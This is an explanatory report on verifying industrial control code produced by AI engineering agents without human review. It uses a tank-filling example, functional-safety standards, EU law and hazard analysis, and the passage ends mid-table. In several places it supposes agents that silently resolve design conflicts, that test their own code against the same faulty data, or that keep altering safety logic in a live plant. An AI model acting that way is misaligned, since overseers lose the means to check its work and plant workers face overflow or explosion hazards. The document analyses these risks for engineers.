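# Verifying industrial control software and plants engineered by AI agents without human review

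## What engineering agents do, and where people still check their work

Industrial control software operates machines and process plants. Most of it runs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that read sensors and switch valves, motors and heaters in response, in a cycle that usually repeats many times a second. Control engineers write the programs, and other people check them before a plant starts, often several times.

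In 2026 two large suppliers of industrial control equipment, Siemens of Germany and Rockwell Automation of the United States, presented AI agents that do part of the engineers' work. These agents plan, write, configure and test control software by operating the engineering tools themselves. Siemens states that engineers review and approve everything its agent for process plants produces. If a plant owner dropped that review, something else would have to find the errors that people find now.

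### A tank with two control systems

A pump, P1, pushes liquid through an inlet valve, V1, into a tank five metres tall, and a process downstream draws the liquid off. A level transmitter, LT1, measures the height of the liquid and sends the PLC an electric current: 4 milliamps when the tank is empty, 20 when it is full. Filling should start when the level falls to 1.5 metres and stop at 4 metres. In Structured Text, the text-based PLC language in the international standard IEC 61131-3, the core of the program could look like this:

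```
IF Level <= 1.5 THEN Filling := TRUE;  END_IF;
IF Level >= 4.0 THEN Filling := FALSE; END_IF;
OpenV1 := Filling;
RunP1  := Filling AND V1IsOpen;
```

The PLC runs these lines once per scan, typically every few milliseconds or few tens of milliseconds. Each scan, it reads its inputs into memory, runs the program from top to bottom and writes the results to its outputs. When the level is between 1.5 and 4 metres, neither of the first two conditions holds, so `Filling` keeps its value from the previous scan and the pump does not start and stop with every ripple. The last line contains an interlock, logic that forbids an action while a stated condition holds. P1 may not run until a switch on V1 confirms that the valve is open, because pumping against a closed valve can overheat the pump.

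If two lines set the same output in one scan, the later one takes effect, so their order matters. Suppose someone adds a maintenance function further down: `IF ManualStart THEN RunP1 := TRUE; END_IF;`. This line compiles and looks harmless on its own, but it lets P1 run against a closed valve.

IEC 61131-3 also defines graphical languages. Ladder Diagram looks like the relay circuits that PLCs replaced, Function Block Diagram connects boxes with signal lines, and Sequential Function Chart arranges a process into steps. Suppliers have their own dialects; Siemens calls its version of Structured Text "Structured Control Language". Large process plants often use a distributed control system, in which many controllers share one engineering database and one set of operator stations. Operators monitor and control the plant through a human-machine interface (HMI), a display that shows levels, valve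 positions and alarms and accepts commands. The HMI is also software, and a wrong number on it can mislead an operator even when the control logic is correct.

P1, V1, LT1 and their PLC belong to the basic control system, which runs the process in normal operation. If LT1 sticks at 3 metres during a fill, the program still runs as its author intended, but `Filling` stays true and the tank would overflow without a separate safety system. That system has its own sensor, logic and valve. When the liquid reaches a high-high level switch at 4.6 metres, the safety logic closes XV1, a shut-off valve in the same inlet line. This action is called a safety function. Because the two systems share none of these parts, a mistake in the filling program cannot overflow the tank by itself. An agent with write access to both programs would weaken that guarantee, because it could introduce the same misreading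 of the plant into both.

### Who checks what between requirements and handover

A control project usually begins with written requirements, in which process engineers and the future owner set down what the plant must do, including the filling limits, the pump interlock and the action on high-high level. Operators, process engineers and control engineers then meet to go through the document, argue about it and sign it. An operator may point out that the tank also needs draining for cleaning, which nobody had written down.

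Next, in the design stage, engineers choose instruments, draw the wiring and list every signal. According to Siemens (2026), electrical and automation engineers work one after the other in different tools, so someone has to retype device lists, reconcile mismatched names and track late hardware changes. In a process plant, the lists cover thousands of sensors, valves and pumps, each with its own settings and alarm limits. Siemens reports that moving these lists into the control system by hand can take weeks or months. A second engineer normally compares the lists with the drawings.

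LT1 measures from 0 to 5 metres, but a copying error in the program's signal list gives its range as 0 to 4. The program therefore computes a level that is only 80 percent of the true one. It stops filling when the computed level reaches 4.0 metres, but by then the liquid is at 5.0 metres, the brim. In practice, the high-high switch at 4.6 metres would act first, so the plant would rely on its safety system for everyday filling from the start.

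The compiler accepts the wrong range because 4 and 5 are both valid numbers. The next human check is code review, in which a colleague checks the program against the requirements and house rules. Customers may also review the code. Girish Arunagiri, a product manager at Siemens, says in Tech Briefs' *Agentic AI Moves from Hype to Reality in Automation Engineering* that engineers who program for carmakers send the code back to the manufacturer to meet its guidelines. A reviewer would spot the error by checking the range against LT1's data sheet, but probably not by reading the code alone.

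Before the control cabinet leaves the workshop, the supplier and the customer hold a factory acceptance test, in which testers feed in artificial signals and check the displayed readings. Suppose the display shows 4.0 metres at 20 milliamps when it should show 5.0. Testers will stop the test if they took the expected value from the data sheet, but not if they took it from the program's signal list, which contains the same error.

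Next, electricians pull cables and inspectors check terminals, labels and power supplies. This work would not expose a wrong range, but site commissioning, which brings the installed equipment into operation, would. It starts with loop checks, in which a technician applies a known pressure to LT1 and a colleague compares it with the reading on the display. The team then tests the interlocks and fills the tank with water before letting in the real liquid. When the dipstick showed 4 metres of water, the display would read 3.2, and somebody would ask why. Experienced commissioning engineers also notice problems that no test sheet lists, such as a valve mounted backwards or a pump that sounds wrong.

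At handover, the owner receives the program, drawings, test records and a list of open defects. The owner's engineer confirms that the program in the controller is the version that passed the tests, then signs.

### The agent's working loop

An engineering agent begins by reading the existing project's program blocks, data types, device lists and display screens. It divides the task into steps, writes code or settings for each one, and runs the compiler, correcting the code if there are errors. It then writes and runs tests, fixes any failures and tests again. The final step would be deployment, in which the finished program is downloaded into a controller. Siemens describes a similar cycle in its April 2026 launch release, in which the agent breaks a task into steps, carries them out, evaluates the result against the project's requirements and iterates until the work is ready for review.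 Siemens's version therefore stops before deployment and hands the work to a person.

For the tank, an agent might read that filling stops at 4 metres, write the four lines above, and generate a test that sets `Level` to 4.1 and expects `Filling` to turn false. That test would catch a reversed comparison sign. It would still pass if the transmitter range were wrong, because it sets the level directly and skips the conversion from milliamps to metres. A test of the conversion would also pass if the agent took the expected value from the same faulty list. The loop makes the code, the tests and the agent's reading of the project consistent with each other, but checking them against the actual transmitter requires information from outside the loop.

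Siemens' newer agent for process plants does a narrower job and checks its work against more outside sources. As Siemens describes it, the agent takes an engineering list and, for each sensor, valve or pump, selects a template from the project library, creates a chart of control logic from it, names the chart according to the plant's naming scheme and fills in alarm limits and units. Before engineers apply any changes, it compares the result with the engineering data and the customer's standards, verifies signal addresses and flags missing connections. When engineers upload a revised list, it proposes changes only where the data differ. These checks would catch a range for LT1 that differs from the list, but if the list itself wrongly says 4 metres, the agent will reproduce the error.

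### What Siemens and Rockwell offer

Siemens launched the Eigen Engineering Agent on April 20, 2026, at the Hannover Messe trade fair. It connects to TIA Portal, the company's engineering software for factory automation. The product page, *Eigen Engineering Agent*, lists its tasks as writing PLC code in Structured Control Language and Ladder, writing test logic, fixing compile errors, creating operator displays, setting drive parameters, and configuring hardware and networks. Customers can already hand over much of the design and coding, and some of the testing.

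Two extensions followed on June 17. One reads electrical design files, detects inconsistencies and "resolves or flags them", adds the devices to the project and generates the signal names. The difference between resolving and flagging matters in a plant without reviewers, because an agent that resolves a conflict between two drawings without flagging it has made a design decision. The other extension turns a plain-language description of a machine into a complete project within minutes. Siemens calls these projects "standards-compliant", meaning that they follow the Siemens Automation Framework, the company's own reference for how to structure a TIA Portal project. Compliance makes a program tidy and familiar to other engineers, but it is not evidence that the program will keep a tank from overflowing.

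On November 25 Siemens extended the agent to SIMATIC PCS 7, its distributed control system for industries such as chemicals, pharmaceuticals, and oil and gas. The chemical company BASF is among the first users to test it. Besides building control modules, the agent answers questions about existing logic, such as how a temperature signal reaches the shutdown logic. That could save a lot of work in old plants, where Siemens says tracing a single interlock through incomplete documentation can take hours. Siemens also says the number of paid Eigen licences more than tripled between July and October 2026, with customers in more than 30 countries.

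All the performance figures come from Siemens. At launch, after a pilot with over 100 companies in 19 countries, Siemens claimed that the agent completes work two to five times faster than manual methods, with 50 percent greater engineering efficiency and "up to 80 percent higher solution quality". In the June release, Siemens dropped the "up to" and claimed an 80 percent improvement in quality. Siemens doesn't explain in either release what solution quality means or how it was measured. For process plants, Siemens gives a more cautious initial estimate of around 20 to 60 percent less time on specific tasks, depending on the project and the engineers' experience. That would make a task 1.25 to 2.5 times faster, well below the two to five times claimed for factory work, though the tasks differ. None of these figures is an error rate, and anyone who wanted to drop human review would need to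 know how many faults remain in the agent's finished work and how serious they are.

Rockwell announced FactoryTalk Conductor on October 21, 2026. It is an orchestration platform, software that passes a task between several agents and engineering tools. Lagonsin (2026), in *Rockwell launches AI orchestration platform for factories*, reports that users start a task with an ordinary-language prompt and that the platform will link four Rockwell programs at launch: Studio 5000 Logix Designer, in which engineers write PLC code; Logix Echo, which imitates a controller on an ordinary computer; Emulate3D, which simulates equipment; and FactoryTalk Optix, for operator displays. Customers can use AI models that Rockwell hosts or connect their own, and can build their own agents to run beside the ones Rockwell has verified.

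That combination has most of what a closed loop needs. An agent could write the tank program, run it on the imitation controller and watch a simulated tank fill, without a physical cabinet or any water. Rockwell Automation had promoted the same idea at Hannover Messe in the spring, with a demonstration that combined "autonomous AI agents" with validation against a digital twin, a simulated copy of the equipment. The simulated LT1 would still need a range, and an agent would probably take it from the faulty signal list.

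On December 3 Rockwell Automation (2026) announced a demonstration with the chip company NVIDIA in which a Conductor agent generated PLC code. To keep plant data and proprietary code on site, the agent ran offline on a local industrial computer, inside a sandbox that restricts what it can reach. EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026) reports that Rockwell expects to sell Conductor from the first quarter of 2027 and that the companies gave no results for code quality or safety validation. As of early December 2026, Rockwell has not yet brought its platform to market, while Siemens already has paying customers for its product.

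### What "autonomous" covers

Marketing can give the impression that engineers no longer review the agents' work. Siemens presented its Eigen agent in April as a move "from assistance to autonomous execution". In June it said that the agent plans, executes and validates engineering tasks "end-to-end", and *The new AI agent doesn't just make suggestions* (2026), from its Hungarian branch, described a tool that "independently designs, programs, and monitors automation tasks".

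Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* says that with the agent, "engineers are reviewing output, rather than building from scratch". At the launch, Arunagiri told Tech Briefs to think of Eigen as a "junior programmer" to whom engineers delegate their grunt work, and few plants let a junior programmer download code that nobody else has read. Ron Knight, vice president of engineering at the American integrator Prism Systems, a pilot customer, says in a Siemens case study that developers "will remain essential", both to write good prompts and to make sure that the overall process design works.

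These statements are consistent if "autonomous" describes only the work between the engineer's instruction and the engineer's review. The agent does that work alone, sometimes through many rounds of writing and repair, but people still set the task, judge the result and do nearly all the work at the plant itself. Siemens makes this boundary explicit in the process-industry version, where the agent runs in the engineering environment, separate from the running plant, and engineers decide what moves to production through established testing and approval procedures.

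An agent that writes code several times faster than an engineer also gives reviewers several times more to read, and they know the code less well than if they had written it. A company that bought the agent because it could not find enough engineers will also be short of reviewers. Reviewers could then end up approving code without properly checking it, well before anyone formally abolishes review.

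Neither Siemens nor Rockwell reports in these announcements that an agent commissioned a plant unattended. The pilot customers say the agents helped with code, displays, device configuration and debugging. CASMT, a Chinese builder of production lines for electric vehicles, used Eigen on a line for electromechanical brakes. In Siemens's launch release, CASMT credits Eigen with simpler setup and fewer handoffs between specialists, but does not claim that the line went into service without human checks. Rockwell's December demonstration stopped at an earlier stage, and EconoTimes notes that nothing in it indicates that the generated code goes automatically to a live controller.

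## Which standards and laws apply to software an agent writes

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. Its standards set detailed requirements for the logic that closes valve XV1 when the tank is too full, but very few for the program that fills the tank. This is true whether an engineer or an agent writes the code. The evidence required for the safety logic does change if an agent writes it, because the standards treat software that helps produce safety logic as a tool, and whoever uses the tool has to justify relying on it.

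### From the base standard to the tank

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the base standard for functional safety in all industries. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions. Designers give each function a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable it must be. Part 1 contains the general requirements, Part 2 those for hardware and Part 3 those for software.

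A control system also falls under IEC 61508 if safety depends on it. The draft scope of the next edition covers both control and protection systems, according to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a consultation page from the British standards body BSI. It excludes a single system that can make the risk tolerable on its own and needs less than SIL 1 to do so. Engineers may also use the standard to protect equipment, so the tank's owner could apply it to the interlock that stops P1 from pumping against a closed valve, but would not have to.

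Few PLC programmers work from IEC 61508 directly. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), an industry guide for assessors, describes the usual route. The integrator buys a safety PLC already certified under IEC 61508 and programs it in a limited variability language, such as Ladder Diagram, which restricts what a programmer can express. An assessor then judges the application against the standard for the relevant industry. If the programmer uses a general-purpose language such as C or Ada, IEC 61508 applies in full instead. An agent that chose C for the XV1 logic because it writes C well would create much more work for the owner.

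IEC 61511 is the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems. In the tank, the safety system consists of the high-high level switch, the safety logic and XV1. The standard does not cover the filling program as long as the program is separate from that system and nobody relies on it to prevent an accident.

Two standards, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, apply to machines. If the tank fed a bottling machine, they would cover the circuit that stops the machine when someone opens a guard, but not the code that counts bottles. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the latest consolidated version of IEC 62061, excludes the design of complex programmable subsystems, so machine builders, too, normally buy a certified safety controller. It also sets requirements for how independent software verification must be, which an agent that tests its own code would struggle to meet. ISO 13849 has a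 similar scope, according to the tool vendor LDRA, and builders can combine subsystems designed to either standard.

If one program contains both the filling logic and the trip, the 61508 Association treats all of it as safety-related unless the designers can show that the two parts are independent. The parts must have separate memory, processor time, inputs and outputs, so that a failure in the filling logic cannot disturb the trip. This separation stops one part from interfering with the other while both are running, but it does not prevent an agent from writing the same mistake into both.

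The IEC 62443 series covers the security of industrial control systems as a whole, including ordinary control code. IEC 61508, the safety standard, leaves most security requirements to that series, but it does require designers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions in the hazard analysis. That analysis should cover any agent with permission to change programs.

| Rules | Field | The filling program | The high-level trip |
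|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | All industries | Only if safety depends on it | Yes, usually through an industry standard |
| IEC 61511 | Process plants | Only if it is not separate from the trip, or the owner relies on it for safety | Yes |
| IEC 62061, ISO 13849 | Machines | Only if it carries out a safety function | Yes, if the tank is part of a machine |
| IEC 62443 | Security of control systems | Yes | Yes |
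| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines in the European Union | Yes, if the tank is part of a machine | Yes, if the tank is part of a machine |

Only the last row of the table is law. IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use. They gain force when a contract, an insurer or a regulator relies on them. In the United States, for example, the federal process safety rule requires employers with large quantities of dangerous chemicals to document that their equipment follows recognised good engineering practice, and many use IEC 61511 to do so. In the European Union, if a manufacturer follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the European Commission has listed under a law, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The consultancy Gofore notes in *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) that IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive.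 ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 are harmonised under the Machinery Directive. A new regulation replaces that directive in January 2027, so machine builders will have to check which editions the Commission lists under the new law.

### Why the standard covers programming tools

Engineers can estimate how often wear and ageing will make a relay or valve fail. A programming error is a systematic fault, which is introduced during design or programming and causes a failure whenever the same conditions recur. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 accepts that engineers generally cannot quantify the probability of such failures. The standard instead allows the claim that a safety function meets its target if the developers have met all the requirements for avoiding and controlling faults. Those requirements cover how the developers worked and what tools they used. The current edition, published in 2010, applies both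 to software that forms part of a safety-related system and to software "used to develop" one.

The 2010 edition sorts these tools into three classes by the harm an error in the tool could do. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can contribute directly or indirectly to the executable code. A T2 tool helps to test or verify the program, so a defect in the tool can hide an error but cannot create one. This class includes static analysers, which search code for faults without running it. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that can contribute directly or indirectly to the executable code.

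An engineering agent that writes the XV1 logic is a T3 tool, even though a compiler sits between its Structured Text and the controller, because the definition includes indirect contributions. The definition also includes data, so an agent that only filled in the trip height, the signal range or the input address would still be a T3 tool. For example, a trip height of 5.6 metres instead of 4.6 would leave a five-metre tank unprotected even if the logic were correct.

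When the same agent writes tests, it also does the work of a T2 tool. If it only drafts requirements for a person to turn into code, it resembles the T1 design support tools, which the 2010 edition does not require to be qualified. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a presentation from the testing company UL Solutions, criticises this gap because errors in a T1 tool can also affect safety. For example, if an agent's draft specification gave the wrong trip height, the error would reach the plant even if the code and tests followed the specification correctly.

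All three classes apply only to "off-line" tools, which cannot directly influence the safety system while that system is running. An agent that could download changes to the safety PLC during operation would not fit this definition. The owner would have to justify the agent as part of the safety system itself, which is much harder than justifying a tool.

### What evidence a T3 tool needs

The 61508 Association says an assessor should check that the developers have justified their choice of tool and have documentation that clearly defines its behaviour and any limits on its use. The developers should also have worked out how the tool could fail in ways that affect the program, and what they will do about each possible failure. For a T3 tool, they also need evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation. This evidence can come from a history of successful use in similar environments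 and for similar applications, or from validating the tool by testing it.

The record of a tool's validation includes the version of the tool and its manual, the functions under test, the test cases, the results and the reasons for any failures. The test cases should reflect how the developers will use the tool. One way to validate a new compiler is to rebuild an older application with it, run the full set of tests, and compare the results with those from the old compiler.

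A comparable test for an agent would give it the specifications of, say, 200 finished safety functions and compare its programs with the approved ones. Good results on all 200 would not establish how the agent would interpret the next instruction. A compiler translates a language with a written definition, but an agent interprets drawings, lists and plain-language instructions, and no specification defines the correct output for every such input. For example, "Close the inlet on high level" could mean the 4.0-metre limit or the 4.6-metre switch.

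The same input also doesn't always produce the same output, because developers of language models usually build in some randomness, as CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) points out. If an agent writes a correct trip in 99 of 100 runs, the validation record will look excellent, but the delivered program could still contain a faulty one. A compiler defect, by contrast, normally recurs under the same conditions, so engineers can find it, list it and work around it.

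Updates add to the difficulty because the 61508 Association expects developers to qualify every new version of a support tool. They may reuse evidence from the previous version if the new one is unlikely to contain new faults, but the guide warns that they cannot assume this for complex tools such as compilers. It would be at least as hard to assume for a language model, because retraining can change its behaviour on every task at once. Siemens released versions of its agent in April, June and November 2026, so a user who followed the guide would have had to qualify it three times in eight months, and again after any change to the underlying model. If the vendor hosts the model, the user may not know that it has changed.

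The developers must also record the tool's version and settings for each release, and be able to reconstruct any earlier release. They can store the agent's finished code, but may be unable to get the agent to write it again. Running a fixed model on a local computer, as Rockwell's December demonstration did, would make it easier to freeze the version, but the specification would still be missing.

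History of use could eventually help, but a numerical claim requires a lot of it. EL-Sayed calculates how much for software already in operation, assuming that failures arrive at a constant rate and that the target for SIL 1 is an average of a million hours between failures. The chance of seeing at least one failure within *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−*t*/1,000,000). For 95 percent confidence, this has to equal 0.95, which gives about 3 million hours without a failure, or 4.6 million for 99 percent. One controller would need more than 340 years to accumulate 3 million hours, and a thousand controllers would need about four months. The tank's new program exists in one copy and has no history. Thousands of customers could build up a history for the agent much faster, but each update to the agent would put that history's relevance in doubt.

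Developers do not always meet such a high bar in practice. EL-Sayed's example for a SIL 2 product describes the compiler as highly regarded in the industry and used successfully by the developers on many projects. That may be reasonable for a compiler with decades of use, but the same statement from an owner about a popular engineering agent would be much weaker evidence.

### Checking the tool or checking each output

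A project team can qualify a tool by gathering evidence about it once, before relying on its output, or it can verify each output. If the team verifies each trip the agent writes, it doesn't need a general argument about how well the agent writes trips. The 2010 edition allows for this. The 61508 Association's guide lists checking the outputs and using different tools for the same purpose among the measures against tool failures. The guide still calls for evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its documentation, so output checks reduce the dependence on the agent but don't remove that requirement.

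The third edition of IEC 61508, which is close to completion, would make the exchange between the two explicit. EL-Sayed presented the draft scheme as it stood in November 2024. The scheme puts each tool in one of three impact classes, and automatic code generators are in the highest. It then sets the minimum level of confidence the tool needs, based on its class, how seriously its use could affect functional safety (on a scale from 1 to 4), and where the user would detect its errors. The levels for a code generator are as follows, and a dash means that the scheme sets no minimum.

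| Effect on functional safety | Errors detected on the tool's direct input or output | Errors detected on data derived from it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | – | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

For an agent that writes a function at grade 3, checks on the code itself would lower the required level from 3 to 1. At level 1, the draft highly recommends only proper user documentation and a plan for using the tool. At level 3, it also highly recommends evidence that the vendor specified and verified the tool in a way that avoids systematic faults. At level 4, it also highly recommends evidence of the tool's architecture and of module tests with coverage figures. An AI company could hardly provide such module tests for a neural network, which has no modules in that sense. Under this scheme, verifying each output is the only realistic way to use a language model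 for the more demanding safety functions.

Without human reviewers, however, other software would have to check the code. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 4 distinguishes direct verification of a tool's output, which uses no other software tool, from indirect verification, which relies on one. A person who reads the XV1 logic line by line verifies it directly, while a program that checks the same lines for a forbidden state verifies them indirectly. That program is itself a T2 tool and could miss an error. A plant without reviewers would therefore have almost no direct verification of its code. The final text of the new edition will have to specify how far an automatic check can count as verification of the agent's direct output.

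Even so, a checking program is much easier to justify than an agent. It can have a written specification, give the same answer every time and stay unchanged for years. Suppose the high-high switch opens its contact when the liquid reaches 4.6 metres, so the safety PLC reads "false" both on high level and when the cable breaks. An agent could easily get this backwards and close XV1 on "true". A test that sets the input to false and expects the valve to close would expose the error, whatever model wrote the code and however often its vendor had updated it. But the test is correct only if "false" does mean danger, and someone or something other than the agent has to establish that from the switch's data sheet.

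Checks of this kind are still necessary with current tools. *Culture Clashes* (2026), a paper for the engineering society SAE International on using language models to engineer safety-critical systems, describes the tools as prone to errors and warns that their output may not meet the quality such systems require.

### Edition 3 and the new AI specifications

As of early December 2026, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still current. According to IEC's project entries, final voting on Parts 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 of edition 3 closed on November 13, but these parts are still in development. The rules could therefore change before a project that starts now is commissioned. The new Part 3 moves the tool requirements into a separate Annex H and adds requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change). The new Part 1 has more detailed requirements for people's competence and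 the independence of safety assessors.

Edition 3 deals with artificial intelligence only briefly. The 2025 draft of Part 3 covers the use of AI only through references, in its scope, to outside guidance. These references use three "software technology classes", based on a scheme in an earlier technical report. In class I, developers can apply the existing functional safety standards to the AI technology as they stand. In class II, those standards are sufficient only with additional methods. In class III, no known set of methods is sufficient.

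The drafts differed on which classes the standard covers. The draft of Part 1 covers class I, and class II with additional requirements from another document, but mentions class III only in a note about the hardware that runs such software. BSI's consultation page for Part 3 lists all three classes as within scope. A large language model would probably belong in class III, because nobody can fully specify or inspect its behaviour. But the Structured Text it writes is ordinary code that contains no AI when it runs in the controller. The tool requirements in Annex H will therefore probably matter more for an engineering agent than the AI classes.

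The technical report behind the classes is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It covers three cases: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI systems used to design and develop safety functions. An engineering agent that writes the XV1 logic falls under the third. According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not currently deal with AI technology, and some explicitly forbid its use. Most of the report concerns the first case, and as a technical report it provides information, not requirements.

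Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, includes in the scope the use of AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions". The word "verify" is new compared with TR 5469, and would cover an agent that tests its own code or a second agent that reviews the first one's work. The work was still at an early stage in spring 2026. Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft when its ISO/IEC comment period closed on April 11.

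For process plants, IEC's *Functional safety* (2026) reissues the complete IEC 61511 series as a single package dated June 2026. Some parts may not have changed, so an owner should check the edition of each part before assuming that the rules for the tank's trip differ from last year's.

### European machinery law and the signature

In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. A pump counts as machinery, and so can a pump, valve and controller that a supplier delivers as one working unit. A whole chemical plant usually does not count as a single machine, but many of the machines inside it fall under the regulation.

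The regulation covers more ordinary control code than the functional safety standards do. It requires manufacturers to design control systems so that software faults and errors in the control logic do not lead to hazardous situations, which applies to the filling program of a packaged tank unit as well as to its trip. The regulation doesn't prescribe who or what writes the code. It requires a log of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine enters service, and the log must cover the five years after each upload. This requirement could matter a great deal if an agent revises the software often.

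The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components, and systems in machines, that use machine learning, have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure safety functions. A fixed program that an agent wrote before delivery does not evolve, so it would not fall under this requirement merely because an agent wrote it. If the agent stayed connected and kept adjusting the safety logic, the manufacturer would find it much harder to argue that the requirement did not apply.

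Before the machine goes on the market or into service, the manufacturer draws up an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for meeting the regulation. A person signs it for the manufacturer, giving their name and position. An agent can't sign, and the company that sells the agent doesn't sign for machines that others build with it. A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer and has to sign. The owner of an existing machine can also become its manufacturer through a later change, including a software change, if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs further protective measures. An owner who let an agent modify a machine without review could become its manufacturer without noticing.

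The declaration does not require the signatory to have read the code. But the manufacturer must assess the risks and compile technical documentation showing how the machine meets the requirements. Authorities can demand this documentation, including the source code or programming logic where relevant. A signatory who relied entirely on an agent would need to include other evidence in the documentation.

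The EU's AI Act has limited relevance here. It originally classed AI as high-risk when the AI was a safety component of a machine that needed outside assessment. Under amendments that the European Parliament and the Council agreed on in May 2026, the act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for AI under the Machinery Regulation, so that manufacturers deal with one set of rules. Even under the original act, an agent that only writes the program and has no part in the finished machine was not an obvious safety component. The act still covers AI that serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, but the amendments postpone the obligations for that group until December 2027. An agent with continuing control over a waterworks could come under those rules.

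### The security agencies' guidance of December 2025

The most direct official advice on AI in industrial control comes from security agencies. On December 3, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner bodies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance for owners of critical infrastructure. It covers AI in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment.

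CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because the models can invent plausible but false information. The passage is mainly about AI that advises operators or acts in a running plant, but some choices an agent makes while writing code are also safety decisions. If it picks 4.6 metres as the trip height, or decides that a broken cable should not close XV1, it has decided how the plant will behave in an emergency. The objection is weaker if engineers have already fixed those points and the agent only turns them into code.

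The agencies also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and because an AI system may respond too slowly. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. When AI updates control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state that give a person the chance to intervene. This recommendation comes closest to covering an agent that programs and commissions a plant by itself. They also recommend testing first on separate equipment, then on realistic systems that include real hardware, before going into production.

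An owner who dropped human review would be going against this advice but would not be breaking a law by doing so. The document states that it is voluntary and imposes no requirements. It also leaves existing legal duties in place, and on those the agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety."

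## Deciding what the agent's software must not be trusted to prevent

People can make the main safety decisions before the agent starts work, during the hazard analysis. In this analysis, a team works out what could go wrong in the plant, how bad it would be and which equipment has to prevent it. If nobody will review the agent's code, the team should assume that the code can do the worst thing its outputs allow, and make sure that some protection against each serious accident would still work if it did.

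### From deviations to protection layers

Process engineers usually carry out a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. They take each vessel and pipe in turn and combine guide words such as "more", "less", "no" and "reverse" with level, flow, pressure and temperature. For each deviation that could occur, they write down the causes, the consequences and the existing protection. IEC (2003), the first edition of IEC 61511, requires the analysis to cover start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. It also has to record assumptions, including how often each protection is likely to have to act. For the tank, the first rows could look like this:

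| Deviation | How the agent's program could cause it | Consequence | Protection outside the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level too high | Wrong range for LT1, so filling stops too late | Liquid runs over the brim | High-high switch and XV1; a wall around the tank to hold spills |
| Level too low | `Filling` never turns true | The downstream process runs dry | A low-flow trip on the downstream equipment |
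| No flow while P1 runs | A later line overrides the pump interlock | P1 overheats | A temperature switch in the motor's power circuit |
| Reverse flow | V1 stays open after P1 stops | Liquid drains back through the pump | A non-return valve |

The study can also expose problems that someone reading either program alone would miss. XV1 is in the same inlet line as V1. If XV1 closes on high-high level while the filling program still calls for liquid, V1 stays open, its switch still confirms this, and P1 overheats from pumping against the closed XV1. The trip should therefore also cut the power to P1. Adding a line to the filling program to stop P1 would not be reliable, because the trip acts only when that program has already failed to stop the filling.

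An agent can help draw up the list. Saifoulline (2026), in *Before The Robot Arrives*, argues that a useful factory agent helps engineers discover what could go wrong before installation, rather than approving automation. But some of the information isn't in any file. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, describes an oil and gas project whose designers expected a pressure trip to act rarely. The operations staff, who had worked on similar facilities for years, estimated that it would act about 22 times a year.

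### How much the owner may assume about the filling program

IEC 61511 limits how reliable an analyst may assume an ordinary control system to be. In the 2003 text, the system's dangerous failure rate "shall not be assumed to be better than" 10⁻⁵ per hour. The 2016 edition, which IEC (2026) still included in its February package, applies the same limit to the average frequency of dangerous failures that start an accident sequence. The analyst must therefore assume that the filling program and its hardware fail dangerously at least 0.0876 times a year (10⁻⁵ × 8,760 hours), or about once in 11 years.

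Ed Marszal, who has worked on the American committee for this standard since 1994, calls the limit pessimistic for hardware in a podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis. At that limit, a small plant with 100 control loops would have about ten such failures a year, more than most plants see. He gives two reasons to keep it. A controller that fails less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour performs at least as well as a SIL 1 safety controller, so anyone who claims that performance should have to build the controller like one. People also change ordinary control loops without formal approval, which makes human error more likely. The second reason applies even more strongly to an agent that can rewrite a loop in minutes.

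The figure is the best that an analyst may assume, and the real program may perform much worse. Industry's experience with it also comes from loops that engineers reviewed and commissioned, so it may not hold for a plant that drops the review.

### The arithmetic of the trip

Suppose the tank holds a flammable liquid and the owner will tolerate one overflow in 2,000 years, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. When a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England in December 2005, the vapour exploded. The investigation board recommended a high integrity system to prevent overfilling (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009, *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*).

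Layer of protection analysis multiplies the frequency of the initial failure by the chance that each independent layer fails to stop it. The tank has one such layer, the trip, whose probability of failure on demand (PFD) can therefore be at most:

5 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 0.0876 = 5.7 × 10⁻³

The standard then converts this number into a SIL. It has a second scale, in failures per hour, for functions that must act often or continuously.

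| SIL | PFD | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
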